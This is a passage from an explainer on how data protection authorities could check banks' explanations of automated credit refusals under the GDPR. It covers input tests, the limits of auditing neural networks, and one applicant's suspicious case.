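This check would catch lies but not omissions. If the law also required the smallest change, the inspector would have to search for smaller ones, and failing to find one wouldn't always prove that none existed. If the model uses race as an input, the inspector could more simply test whether race matters by changing only that input, as in the earlier postcode test.

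The strict duty is easy to enforce for a model with readable rules and very hard for a neural network. An inspector can still check whether a company meets parts of it. The CJEU requires that people be able to understand which of their data a company used. If a letter cites a postcode that the model never received, a list of the model's inputs is enough to show that the letter is wrong. But if a bank says that its network treated a short credit history as a sign of risk, the inspector may be unable to confirm or refute the claim, and the bank itself may not know whether it is true.

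Applicants can't run any of these checks themselves. Data protection authorities could, because the GDPR gives them the power to obtain all the information they need from a company, but somebody first has to suspect a problem. CK had reason to be suspicious because the agency's good score didn't match the refusal. If the agency had sent her a low score with the same remark about equal weighting, she would have had much less reason to think anything was wrong.
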